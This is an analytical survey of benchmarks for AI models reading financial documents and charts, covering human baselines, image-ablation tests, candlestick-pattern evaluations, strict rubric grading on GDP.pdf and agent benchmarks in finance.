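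*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* assumes a human accuracy of 82.8%, based on annotators who worked full-time for several weeks, without time pressure and with instructions to double-check every answer. The paper calls this figure an upper bound on how reliable analysts would be under ordinary deadlines.

In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), three annotators answered 30 timed questions about the US Treasury Bulletin, a government publication full of financial tables. When they had the exact pages they needed, they got 51.1% right and took an average of 19.2 minutes per question. When they had to search the whole collection, they got 34.6% right and took 31.4 minutes. They knew they were being timed and had to finish each question in one sitting, which may have encouraged them to submit answers they hadn't checked. A model that scores above 34.6% has done better than people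 under those conditions, but this doesn't show that it would do better than a Treasury specialist with more time.

In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), specialist training matters most for spreadsheets. Its annotators had good general office skills but no specialism, and one person answered each question in a single pass. They scored 78.6% on Word files, 68.3% on PowerPoint and 45.9% on Excel. The paper treats the Excel score as the least informative guide to what a person can achieve.

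Even experienced professionals aren't a perfect standard when a task has no single right answer. *FrontierFinance* (2026) had experts complete long tasks such as building financial models in spreadsheets. Their formulas worked and their spreadsheets were easy to audit, but some forecasts assumed that a cost would remain a fixed percentage of sales, or used a short historical average despite a visible trend. A grader who treated the experts' forecasts as the reference would mark down an AI model for a better-argued forecast. Actual completion times also differed from the estimates by about 30%, so claims about how many hours a model saves need measured times.

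### What two experts can support

Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of how well the people tested perform, but not of how well their profession performs. The FinDocMRE analysts answered so many questions that the sampling error on their overall score is below one point, but a third analyst might still have scored 70% or 88%.

Suppose the standard deviation of scores among securities analysts is 8 points. The average of two analysts would then be within about 11 points of the profession's average 95% of the time, however many questions they answered. FinDocMRE's overall gap of 15 points and its 25-point gap on estimates would probably remain if more analysts were tested, but the 9-point gap on questions with one right option might not. With ten analysts, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. Ten analysts answering 300 questions each would therefore be more informative than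 two answering 12,207 each, and would take about an eighth of the total time.

Wrong reference answers lower human scores too. If 7% of FinMR's reference answers were wrong, as in the text and table benchmarks that Tang and colleagues checked, the better instructor's 91% would be nearly perfect. Benchmark builders could correct for this by asking a third expert to review every question the human experts missed, then rescoring both the people and the models.

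## Testing whether models use the images

The analysts who took FinDocMRE beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 25 points on estimates from charts. The gap could come from Gemini misreading the charts or from mishandling figures that it had read correctly. To try to find out which, researchers either label the mistakes in a model's written reasoning or change the input and see what happens to the answers.

### What error labels can show

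*Understanding Financial Reasoning in AI* reports that image recognition failures account for 72.84% of the models' errors on FinMR. To produce a figure like this, someone compares a model's written steps with a correct solution, finds where they differ, and assigns the error to a category. FinMR uses five categories: image recognition failure, misunderstood question, wrong formula, no answer found, and "others".

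The label describes what the model wrote, which may not be what caused the wrong answer. GPT-4o's mistake on the spot-rate question counts as a misreading, but the model may not have known the method. Such cases seem to be common, because FinMR reports that many of its images take financial expertise to interpret.

Giving each failure a single label also hides any other errors. Tang and colleagues sorted 100 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on FinMMR into 30 perception errors, 38 reasoning errors and 32 computation errors, although some of the failures involved more than one error. For example, the receivables question counts as a perception error, but correcting the misread figure would not have made Claude's answer right.

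A label identifies the cause only if correcting that one step makes the answer right. One case in the *Supplementary Material for FinMMR* passes this check. The question is what a company pays after tax, as a yearly percentage, to borrow through a 15-year bond. The bond has a face value of $1,000 and pays 12% interest. It sells for $15 less than face value, the underwriter takes $30, and the tax rate is 40%. The company receives $955, so the $45 shortfall costs it $3 a year:

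(120 + 3) ÷ ((1,000 + 955) ÷ 2) = 12.58% before tax

12.58% × (1 − 0.40) = 7.55% after tax

Claude had every figure right but applied the tax to the $120 of interest and not to the $3, which gives 7.67%. Moving the tax to the end of the calculation fixes the answer, so the label "knowledge reasoning error" is fair. Researchers could test other labels by giving the model the correct figure or the missing rule and asking again.

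### Captions in place of images

In FinMR's one test of whether models use the images, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored more than 20 points lower when given GPT-4o's captions instead of the images.

A poor caption would produce the same gap even if Gemini read images badly. Suppose the caption for Harrow's chart were "a bar chart of yearly revenue, which rose in 2025". This is accurate but leaves out the 600, so no model could calculate earnings per share from it.

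Relying on captions lowered scores furthest on mathematical questions, where a missing number would matter most. Gemini lost 36 points on these questions and 14 on expertise questions, and Claude lost 30 and 16.

But missing numbers can't be the whole explanation. Working from the same GPT-4o captions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 66.42% of the mathematical questions correctly and Gemini answered 34.70%, or about 55% and 13% after correcting for guessing among four options. The captions must therefore have contained enough information to answer many of the questions Gemini got wrong. Gemini may reason less well from a written description than from a picture, or DeepSeek-R1 may be better at recovering data from clumsy text.

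On FinMMR's table questions, by contrast, replacing the images with GPT-4o's transcriptions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score from 78.71% to 82.24% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by two points. DeepSeek-R1, working from the same transcriptions, beat the best model that read the tables as images.

The transcription loses very little. In one example, the table gives a 70% chance of a good economy, in which a portfolio returns 20% or 10% with equal probability, and a 30% chance of a bad one, in which it returns 5% with 60% probability or −10% with 40% probability. The expected return is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × (−1%) = 10.2%, and the transcription keeps every number needed to calculate it in a table cell. FinMR's images also include price trends and distributions, which have no cells to copy. A comparison between images and text therefore shows little unless people have checked the text against the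 image.

### Cropping, marking and filtering

*FinDocMRE* tested models on long reports by showing them the whole report, the whole report with red boxes around the relevant charts, or only those charts, cropped at their original resolution. All the models in this comparison did better with the cropped charts, and Doubao-1.6 Vision gained more than nine points on exact-number questions.

The team concludes that finding scattered evidence is a major obstacle. Cropping removes the search, but it also makes the charts sharper and cuts out the surrounding text. The cropped version also matches the input Gemini 2.5 Pro had when it drafted the questions. Showing whole pages at a higher resolution would help separate the effect of removing the search from the effect of sharper charts.

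Drawing red boxes around the relevant charts often lowered the scores of the stronger models. GPT-5, for example, did worse on questions with several right options when the charts were marked. The boxes should have removed most of the search, so if search were the only problem, they would have helped about as much as cropping. The team suspects that the boxes covered characters or interfered with how the models process the page. Giving the page number in words would point to the chart without drawing on it, and would show whether the boxes lowered the scores.

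FinMMR's irrelevant images allow a similar test. Tang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to label each image as useful or useless, and then to answer using only the useful ones. On 207 medium-difficulty questions, its accuracy was:

| Images the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All, including irrelevant ones | 64.73 |
| Those the model itself kept | 71.56 |
| Only the relevant ones | 77.78 |

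Filtering recovered about half of the loss. The model picked out the right images for 152 questions and answered 124 of those correctly, or 81.58%. That is higher than the 77.78% it scored on all 207 questions when given only the relevant images, so the questions it filtered correctly were probably easier than the rest. It answered about 24 of the other 55 correctly, or 44%.

An irrelevant image can cause errors even if the model takes no numbers from it. In the supplement's example, the model had to calculate how much sales of respiratory products grew between the third and fifth years. It used the right tables but read the fifth-year figure as 150.01 instead of 120.01, which changes the calculated growth from 36.79% to 70.99%. After discarding the irrelevant third image, it read the figure correctly. The effect across the 207 questions was too large to be due to chance alone.

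### Taking the image away

The simplest test is to ask the question without the image. If accuracy barely changes, the benchmark isn't measuring how well models read images. In the 2010s, researchers found that models could answer many questions about photographs from the wording alone. MMMU-Pro, a stricter 2024 version of MMMU, dropped questions that text-only models could answer.

Newer results vary widely between benchmarks. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy on the basic questions fell by 34 to 61 points without the image. On the Korean benchmark in *KMMMU* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.15% to 20.43% and GPT-5 Mini from 21.32% to 9.75%, though some questions could still be answered from the text. In *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), which asks about group conversations, GPT-4o lost only 1.9% on average when it had transcripts but no images.

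GroupToM-Bench interprets that small loss as "severe visual blindness". But people who took the same test lost only 4.0%, so the transcripts must already contain most of what the questions need. A small drop can mean that the model ignores the image or that the question doesn't require it, and a human comparison helps tell these apart.

Removing the images can even raise a model's score. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 2.4 points higher on one set of exams without the images. Models that often misread images may do better without them.

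A more careful version of the test sorts individual questions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, start from models' answers under four conditions: image and text together, the image alone, the text alone, and neither. They then estimate how likely an average model is to succeed in each condition. The extra value of having both is:

success with both − the higher of the two success rates with one

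If models get a question right 70% of the time with both the text and the image, 30% with the text alone and 25% with the image alone, having both adds 40 points over the better single source. If the text alone gives 68%, having both adds only 2 points, and the question is nearly useless as a test of combining them.

This estimate depends on which models take part. If none of them can read a certain kind of chart, removing the chart doesn't change their answers, so a question that needs it appears not to. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the models' answers with a separate estimate of where the relevant information lies, calculated from the question's content. They checked the results against human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three general benchmarks, including MMMU, and their method matched the labels better than the alternatives they tried.

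The same check would catch financial questions that need no image, such as FinMMR's question about market capitalization.

If accuracy collapses without the image, the result is harder to interpret than if accuracy holds steady, because the model was using something in the image but not necessarily the right thing. For example, a model that forecasts a rise whenever the line slopes upwards depends on the chart, even though it ignores everything else in it.

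### Why real price charts can't settle it

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) examines this problem for candlestick charts. Part of the benchmark's name refers to a market that behaves as a martingale, a process whose current value is the best forecast of its future value. Chart readers look for patterns such as a breakout, in which the price closes above its recent trading range. Many take a breakout on heavy trading volume as a sign of a further rise and consider one on light volume likely to fail.

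Breakouts tend to come at the end of rising trends. A model that studies the last few bars and a model that only notices an upward slope will therefore give the same forecast on most real charts. Wang proves that if the two cues coincide closely enough, no score computed from those charts can reliably tell the models apart. Suppose a test uses m charts and the trend and the pattern disagree on a share ε of all charts. Then any rule for deciding which kind of model is which has a worst-case error rate of at least:

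½ × (1 − m × ε)

If they disagree on one chart in 1,000 and the test has 100 charts, the error rate is at least ½ × (1 − 0.1) = 45%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. This bound applies to any measure computed from the charts, the outcomes and the model's forecasts, including accuracy.

The limit disappears when trend and pattern disagree often. If they differ on one chart in 20, 100 charts would include about five disagreements, and the formula would no longer rule anything out. The theorem shows that real charts are useless for this purpose in some possible markets, but not how close actual markets are to those. A researcher who could recognise the disagreeing charts in a large collection could score only those, but creating such charts is easier and doesn't depend on how often they occur naturally.

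Wang makes matched pairs of charts by changing the pattern and keeping the earlier trend. A model that follows the trend should give the same forecast for both charts, while a model that reads the pattern should change its forecast. The probability of confusing the two kinds of model shrinks exponentially as the number of pairs grows.

### Four artificial markets

The benchmark starts from public price and volume data, hides names, dates and absolute prices, and draws charts that usually cover 60 periods. It then sets the outcomes itself, which creates four markets:

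- In the first, the future has nothing to do with the chart. One version scores each chart against both a rise and a fall, so the best forecast is always 50%.
- In the second, Wang inserts patterns and makes matched pairs. A breakout on high volume, for example, becomes a failed breakout when the final closing price drops back inside the range and the last volume bar shrinks. The older bars stay the same.
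- In the third, past trends predict the outcome in one set of charts, have no relation to it in another, and point the wrong way in a third. A model that only follows the trend looks skilled on the first set and fails on the last.
- In the fourth, the same patterns appear in trending, sideways and very volatile markets, and a good model should commit itself less often when volatility is high.

Each model that completed the evaluation received 800 samples from each of the first two markets and 400 from each of the others. It had to give a direction, a probability of a rise and the part of the chart that supported its forecast, but it could decline to forecast.

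The results below use four measures. The first is how many points higher the forecasts in the unpredictable market were for the fifth of charts with the strongest past rise than for the fifth with the weakest. The second is the AUC on inserted patterns, which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a rise to a chart with a bullish pattern than to one with a bearish pattern. The third is the share of matched pairs in which the forecast moved in the direction the rule implies, counting no change as half. Chance is 0.5 for the second and third measures. The fourth is the AUC where trends predict the outcome minus the AUC where they point the wrong way, which is about zero for a model that ignores trends.

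| Model | Effect of past trend (points) | AUC on inserted patterns | Matched pairs | Trend difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 13.3 | 0.512 | 0.430 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4 | 0.517 | 0.466 | 0.455 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.6 | 0.488 | 0.444 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2 | 0.486 | 0.504 | 0.520 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 11.3 | 0.469 | 0.507 | 0.399 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.0 | 0.478 | 0.499 | 0.591 |
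| Trained control | 11.4 | 0.963 | 0.909 | −0.465 |
| Trained control, calibrated | 1.2 | 0.952 | 0.832 | −0.019 |

All seven ordinary models followed the trend, and none detected the inserted patterns much better than chance. In a regression that separates the effects of the trend and the patterns, a past rise one standard deviation stronger raised a 50% forecast to between 55% and 60%, depending on the model. The inserted patterns had no clear effect on the three open-weight models and moved the forecasts of the four commercial models slightly in the wrong direction.

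Following the trend a little can be reasonable. Nothing available to the models showed that the market was unpredictable, and someone who believes that rising shares tend to keep rising would also forecast above 50%. But a 30-point difference, as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, is very hard to justify on those grounds.

Wang's controls, multimodal models trained specifically on the inserted patterns, show that the task is possible. The best control's output moved in the right direction on 91% of the pairs. A simple set of pattern rules applied to the price data, without any image, reached an AUC of 0.964. The best control also learned a new shortcut, predicting against the trend (trend difference of −0.465). The calibrated version was somewhat less accurate on the pairs but almost free of that bias. A benchmark that used only the matched pairs would have ranked the more biased control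 first.

### Why the ordinary models failed

The open-weight models gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86–96% of the pairs, despite the edit. The commercial models changed their probabilities more often, but only 36–46% of those changes were in the direction the rule implies.

Much of this comes from one type of pattern, the breakout on low volume, in which the price moves up but the rule treats the move as a bad sign. The matched-pair score on these pairs was only 0.12, so the models evidently detected the rise in the last bars and took it as a good sign. If such pairs made up a third of the total for the commercial models, their score on the remaining pairs would average about 0.61, and the near-chance total would hide a modest ability to read the other patterns.

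This makes the result as much about financial conventions as about vision. Wang claims only that a model presented as able to read candlestick charts should respond to the patterns consistently, not that the patterns predict real prices. A model may detect a low-volume breakout but not apply the rule for interpreting it. One version of the benchmark's prompts includes a card of rules, and separate scores for that version would help show whether models fail to detect the patterns or don't apply the rules.

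Wang also tested whether the models' explanations reflected what their forecasts were based on. If they did, changing the bars a model cited, such as the last five, should move its forecast more than an equally large change elsewhere. The average difference was below two percentage points for every model, and negative for four of the seven. For the commercial models, the test was too small to rule out a slight positive effect.

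The models passed one test, in which swapping red and green changed the average forecast by at most half a point. The different colour conventions on Chinese and American charts therefore don't explain the failures.

### Limits of the artificial charts

A classifier could tell charts with inserted patterns from those in the unpredictable market with an AUC of 0.93, so a model might be reacting to other traces of the editing instead of to the pattern. To check for this, Wang gave more weight to pairs whose background looked like ordinary market data.

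The matched-pair scores barely changed, and Wang concludes that the finding is stable. But the AUC on inserted patterns fell from about 0.5 to between 0.31 and 0.34 for all seven models, well below chance. The models still didn't recover the patterns, so the main conclusion holds, but how poorly they scored depends on how the charts are weighted. The check also can't correct for traces that Wang didn't record.

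The benchmark covers single charts without news or other context. The commercial models it tests are older than those in use in December 2026, and the open-weight ones have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Candlestick questions with computable answers

Wang's test requires a forecast, so a model can fail it by disagreeing with the rule. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* presents FinKLineBench, an October 2026 benchmark that avoids this problem by asking what a chart contains. Its 1,200 questions cover 138 types of task and have answers that can be checked against the chart. Five financial experts and 25 graduate students wrote the answers, with at least two people on each question.

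One typical task is to decide whether trading volume confirms a crossover, the point where one moving average passes another. The solver has to find the date of the crossover on the price panel, locate that date on the volume panel, and compare that day's volume with earlier days. An error of one day in the crossover date makes every later step wrong.

The team tested ten models that answered directly from the image and several that could run code while they worked. With code, a model can crop a panel, measure a bar, line up dates across panels or calculate an average, and then look at the result before continuing. Scores are in percent:

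| Task group | Best direct answer | Qwen3.5-9B, direct | Qwen3.5-9B with code | Fin-Thinker, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single visual elements | 94.7 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 97.7 |
| Dates and panels | 41.7 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 51.8 |
| Financial patterns | 32.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 47.8 |
| Several steps combined | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| All questions | 40.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 53.2 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the best direct answers on single elements, such as a bar's colour or the highest point, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the best overall. Strong models can therefore identify the parts of a candlestick chart well enough, but their accuracy falls by more than half when they have to connect those parts across dates and panels.

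Using code made Qwen3.5-9B slightly worse, because only 10.3% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Fin-Thinker is the same model after further training. It was first trained on 32,184 worked solutions that include code, intermediate images and corrected mistakes, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded working code and correct answers. It beat the best direct-answer model, Claude Opus 4.8, by 13 points, although Opus is far more capable in general.

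Training Qwen3.5-9B on answers alone, with the same questions and charts, raised its score only to 29.2%. Training on written reasoning raised it to 34.6%, and training on the worked solutions with code raised it to 49.1%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the version trained on solutions with code had first been trained on 20,480 simpler examples. Training on solutions that included a mistake and its correction raised the score about five points more than training on solutions that were correct from the start.

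Fin-Thinker trained on 77 of the 138 task types. It scored 55.3% on those and 50.5% on the other 61, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It evidently learned more than how to answer particular types of question, although the training and test charts come from the same kinds of source.

For each correct answer, the grounding judge, GPT-5.6, also examines the original chart, the code and its output to decide whether every required observation is there. Of Fin-Thinker's 638 correct answers, about 517 passed. Qwen3.5-9B with code got 240 right, but only about 98 passed, so most of its correct answers did not rest on the evidence it had collected.

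These results don't show how running code would affect the strongest models, because the team tested it only with Qwen3.5-9B, Fin-Thinker and other models built for working with images. GPT-o1 gained 18 points or more on FAMMA-LivePro when it could run programs, but it struggled there mostly with arithmetic. A program can fix arithmetic errors but can't help a model that reads the wrong bar in a chart.

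The judge's verdicts still depend on reading a record of the model's work. Since the team drew many of the charts with a program, it could also redraw them with one bar or date changed and check whether the models' answers change to match.

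## Whether benchmark scores carry over to professional work

Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 95.8% of the questions in Japan's 2026 professional finance exams. On GDP.pdf, which uses professionals' questions about documents from their own jobs, it passed 29.8% of the items. Part of that gap comes from how the benchmark's builders chose and marked the questions, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much skill the model loses outside an exam.

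### Questions from professionals' own files

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 questions that Surge AI, a data services company, released in April 2026. The questions are spread evenly over ten fields, including insurance, real estate and law, so about ten concern finance. Each contributor supplied a PDF from their own work, a question they might have typed to an assistant, and a first answer. The files total 4,592 pages, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Models receive the original PDFs and no tools.

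The team tested each question on several leading models and kept it only if at least two made a major error, such as giving a wrong answer, missing the decisive evidence or inventing a claim. It rejected ambiguously worded questions and those that a model could answer from general knowledge.

On the finance documents, models typically took a value from the column next to the correct one or from the wrong note. They also lost track of the columns when a table continued on the next page. In Harrow's accounts, using the 2024 cost of sales ($340 million) instead of the 2025 figure ($360 million) would raise earnings per share from $1.40 to $1.80. If the table broke across pages below its header, the second page would show 340 and 360 with no years above them.

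Some failures in other fields could easily happen in finance too. One test gave models an automated property valuation based on comparable sales, three of them marked "PENDING". Every model in the first round of tests took the word as a sign that the sale prices were unreliable, but it was in the column for registration dates, and the valuation already included the prices. Another question required sorting companies by the date they introduced a benefit. Most models ignored a footnote that changed one company's date and moved it out of the top five. Company accounts also use footnotes to correct or qualify the figures above them.

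Long files weren't necessarily harder. Some of the most difficult questions take up only one line and concern just one table or image.

### Passing every criterion

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader applies to an answer. For GDP.pdf, an expert writes each criterion so that the verdict is yes or no. Suppose an analyst asks for Harrow's basic earnings per share in 2025, with the working. The rubric might have five criteria:

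- The answer is $1.40.
- The response gives net income as $75 million.
- It subtracts the $5 million of preferred dividends.
- It divides by the average share count of 50 million.
- It doesn't call the figure diluted earnings per share, which would also count shares that the company may have to issue later.

A response that divides by the year-end share count gets $1.25 and meets three of the five criteria, so its rubric score is 60%. A response that gets everything else right but calls the figure "diluted" meets four and scores 80%. Both count as failures in the strict pass rate, the share of items on which a response meets every criterion. Garre and colleagues rank models by this rate, averaged over five attempts at each item.

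One question in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* is about the forms of an inherited tissue disorder caused by mutations in one gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related syndrome as a separate form of the disorder. The strict rate counts this answer the same as a completely wrong one.

GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria, or almost 13 per item. If a model met each criterion 91% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated, it would meet every criterion on about 30% of the items. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the best models probably meet somewhat fewer than 91% of the criteria. Exam scores would also be lower if they were graded this way. A model that is right on 95.8% of exam questions would get every answer right in only about 57% of groups of 13.

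The rule also makes the benchmark sensitive to faulty criteria. If 1% of them were wrong, correct answers would fail on about 12% of the items.

A model judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, grades each criterion separately, without access to the PDF or the reference answer. This keeps the task simple, but the judge can't penalise a false claim that the expert didn't anticipate. A response could meet all five of the Harrow criteria, falsely claim that the preferred dividends had doubled since 2024, and still pass.

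### What the pass rate describes

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass rate of 17 models, at 30.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5. Three models had a pass rate of 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first on FinDocMRE, had a pass rate of 17%.

Garre and colleagues caution that these rates describe tasks selected to defeat models, not professional document work at large. This kind of selection can lower scores greatly. If three models each answer 85% of ordinary questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them would fail on about 61 of every 1,000 questions. On those questions, the three models would average only 31%. A newer model that took no part in the screening would do better, unless it made the same mistakes.

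The paper still concludes that its results don't support unsupervised use. That may be right, but a firm deciding whether to allow it would need to know the pass rate on the firm's own questions, including the easy ones.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in benchmarks that leading models fail, and it publicises their use, including Anthropic's citation of GDP.pdf when it released Claude Fable 5. But the questions, files, rubrics and grading code are public, so others can check the results. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in early September and got slightly lower scores than Surge AI, with 33.2% against 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.2% against 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 31% and 27% for the same two models, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. The sample of questions adds much more uncertainty, up to 9 points either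 way for a model scoring near 30%.

By mid-November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led the leaderboard on Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* page with 35.0%, followed by GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, slightly less than Fable 5. The leaderboard had no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon.

Gemini 4 Neon ranked first in Artificial Analysis' own runs of GDP.pdf in late November, with 33.4%. The firm also publishes an index of overall ability, in which GDP.pdf has 5% of the weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.2 leads that index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, so it must have been tested on GDP.pdf and presumably scored no higher than Neon.

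The questions and rubrics have been public since April, so developers could have trained newer models on them. If any did, they gained little, because the top score on Surge AI's leaderboard rose only about four points between July and November.

### Agents with files and tools

Answering a question about one PDF is a small part of an analyst's job. Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that can open files, use software and work through a task in many steps. *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, January 2026) tested eight agents on tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt.

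Gemini 3 Pro came fourth in that test, so it completed at most 24% of it. The same model scored 97.6% on CFA Level I mock exams, 92.1% on FinMTM's questions with one right option, and 73.8% on UniFinEval, where experts wrote the questions to resemble professional practice. Its scores fall as the tests get closer to professional work, though the tests are also marked differently.

Agents have improved quickly since then. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page includes DAYJOB: Finance, which tests agents on long tasks in corporate finance, banking, credit, investing and real assets. It also covers GDP.xlsx, a test of professional spreadsheets, and Chartography, a test of specialised charts that include candlestick charts. These were the scores in late November 2026, in percent, with dashes for missing scores:

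| Model | GDP.pdf | Chartography | GDP.xlsx | DAYJOB: Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0 | – | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.7 | 45.0 | – | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.4 | 53.6 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6 | 46.2 | 23.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.4 | 71.6 | 38.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6 | 66.3 | 30.3 | 42.5 |

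From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the chart score rose by 26 points and the finance-task score tripled, but the GDP.pdf score rose by only 3.5 points. The new models may still overlook footnotes and misalign tables, or some of the GDP.pdf rubrics may be too strict for any model to pass. Testing professionals who haven't seen the rubrics on the items that every model fails would help to tell these explanations apart.

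A GDP.pdf score is also a poor predictor of which model will do well as a finance agent. GPT-5.6 Sol has the second-highest GDP.pdf score in the table but the second-lowest score on finance tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads on charts and spreadsheets but comes fourth on finance tasks. Reading evidence and completing long tasks appear to be partly separate abilities, so a firm that wants a finance agent should directly test how well models complete long tasks.

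Tax is especially hard for agents, as it was for models in the Japanese exams. DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total, and a model passes an attempt if it meets 95% of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%.

Claude Fable 5 is the easiest model to follow across different kinds of test. It did well on the Japanese exams and scored 71.83% on the corporate finance test CorpFin v2, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* page, but it scored 18.3% on DAYJOB: Finance. The CorpFin score dates from June. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 had more than doubled Fable 5's score on DAYJOB: Finance, so any statement about what finance agents can't do needs a date.

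Even the strongest agents still fail most of the tasks in the hardest tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields, including finance and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12% overall. When the team tested newer models later in November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The benchmark has 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per field, so the overall score is weak evidence of performance in finance.

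In GDPval, experts compare a document, spreadsheet or presentation made by a model with one made by a professional, and choose the better one without knowing which is which. Epoch AI describes 1,320 such tasks in 44 occupations, including some in finance and insurance. A model's spreadsheet with a wrong cell can still win if the professional's has a worse mistake, but the same cell could fail it under a strict rubric.

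The two methods can also rank models differently. In Artificial Analysis's September tests, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP.pdf but scored about 45 rating points lower on the firm's version of GDPval. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a judge would prefer GPT-6 Astra's work about 44% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may do less work than it could, and a benchmark of short questions wouldn't reveal that.

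### From a chart to a recommendation

Financial analysis often ends with advice to buy or sell. *E2A-Bench* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests whether a model's advice follows from the facts in a chart. It doesn't check whether the price later rose, because good reasoning can lead to a bad trade. Its 969 queries cover 323 stocks from HS300, an index of large Chinese companies, with three queries per stock. The model receives 30 trading days of prices and volumes as numbers, as a candlestick chart or as both. It then writes an analysis with its reasons, chooses between buy, sell, hold and uncertain, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

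For each stock, a program calculates ten facts from the price data, such as whether the closing price rose above the highest price of the previous 20 days. The team then calculates four measures:

- The unsupported claim rate is the share of a model's checkable claims that conflict with these facts.
- The inconsistency rate is the share of buy and sell answers in which the reasons point the opposite way.
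- The overconfidence rate is the share of buy and sell answers with a confidence of 4 or 5 when the data contain no strong signal.
- Net decision reliability combines these three rates, calculated for buy and sell answers only, with the share of all answers that say buy or sell.

The formula is:

net decision reliability = share of buy and sell answers × (1 − unsupported claims) × (1 − inconsistency) × (1 − overconfidence)

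Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, had the lowest unsupported claim rate of the 20 models over all its answers, 39.9%. But it said buy or sell in only 6.4% of its answers, or about 62 times. Its net decision reliability was therefore:

0.064 × 0.855 × 0.984 × 0.952 = 5.1%

This placed it 19th. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came first with 32.1% because it answered "buy" or "sell" 82.5% of the time, although 55% of the claims in those answers were unsupported.

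The two measures diverge in one case, where a stock closed at 123.60, above its previous 20-day high of 122.48, on ordinary volume (0.98 times the 20-day average). Gemma 4 E2B made two correct claims and recommended holding. Qwen3.5-9B recommended buying, with a confidence of 4. Three of its four claims were correct, but the fourth, that volume was heavy, was false. Wang and colleagues present the buy recommendation as supported by the evidence. But many traders rely on heavy volume to confirm this kind of price move, so the false claim may have been the most important one, and the formula gives every claim the same weight.

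It also rewards models for taking positions often. Gemma 4 E2B recommended buying or selling only 62 times, compared with about 800 times for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 14.5% of its claims in those cases were unsupported, by far the lowest rate of any model. A cautious firm might well prefer Gemma's recommendations.

Under the published formulas, a program could score 100% by always answering "buy" with a confidence of 3 and giving only vague reasons, because answers with no checkable claims count as having no unsupported ones. Wang and colleagues say that the share of buy and sell answers handles such cases, but this measure penalises only answers that don't take a position.

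Two people also rated how reliably 30 answers went from evidence to recommendation. Net decision reliability correlated with their ratings at 0.466, and the share of buy and sell answers alone correlated at 0.453. On this small sample, the three error rates added almost nothing to the correlation.

The high rates of unsupported claims, such as 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, may partly reflect definitions that the models weren't given. The program counts volume as heavy only above 1.5 times the 20-day average. The standard prompt doesn't mention this limit, so if a model describes volume at 1.4 times the average as "heavy", the program counts the claim as unsupported.

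The comparison of models before and after financial training doesn't depend on those definitions. Wang and colleagues compared three models with versions that had received extra training on financial material, known as fine-tuning. All of them saw the same stocks, but the fine-tuned versions said buy much more often relative to sell:

| Model pair | Buy answers per sell answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|
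| A | 1.41 | 6.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 4.00 |
| C | 1.84 | 7.73 |

Of the 2,907 answers from the fine-tuned models, 455 were "buy" where the original model's answer was "hold", "uncertain" or not readable. The fine-tuned models also made 34–40% fewer checkable claims than the original models. After fine-tuning, net decision reliability rose by 1.5 points for one pair of models and fell by about 7 points for the other two pairs.

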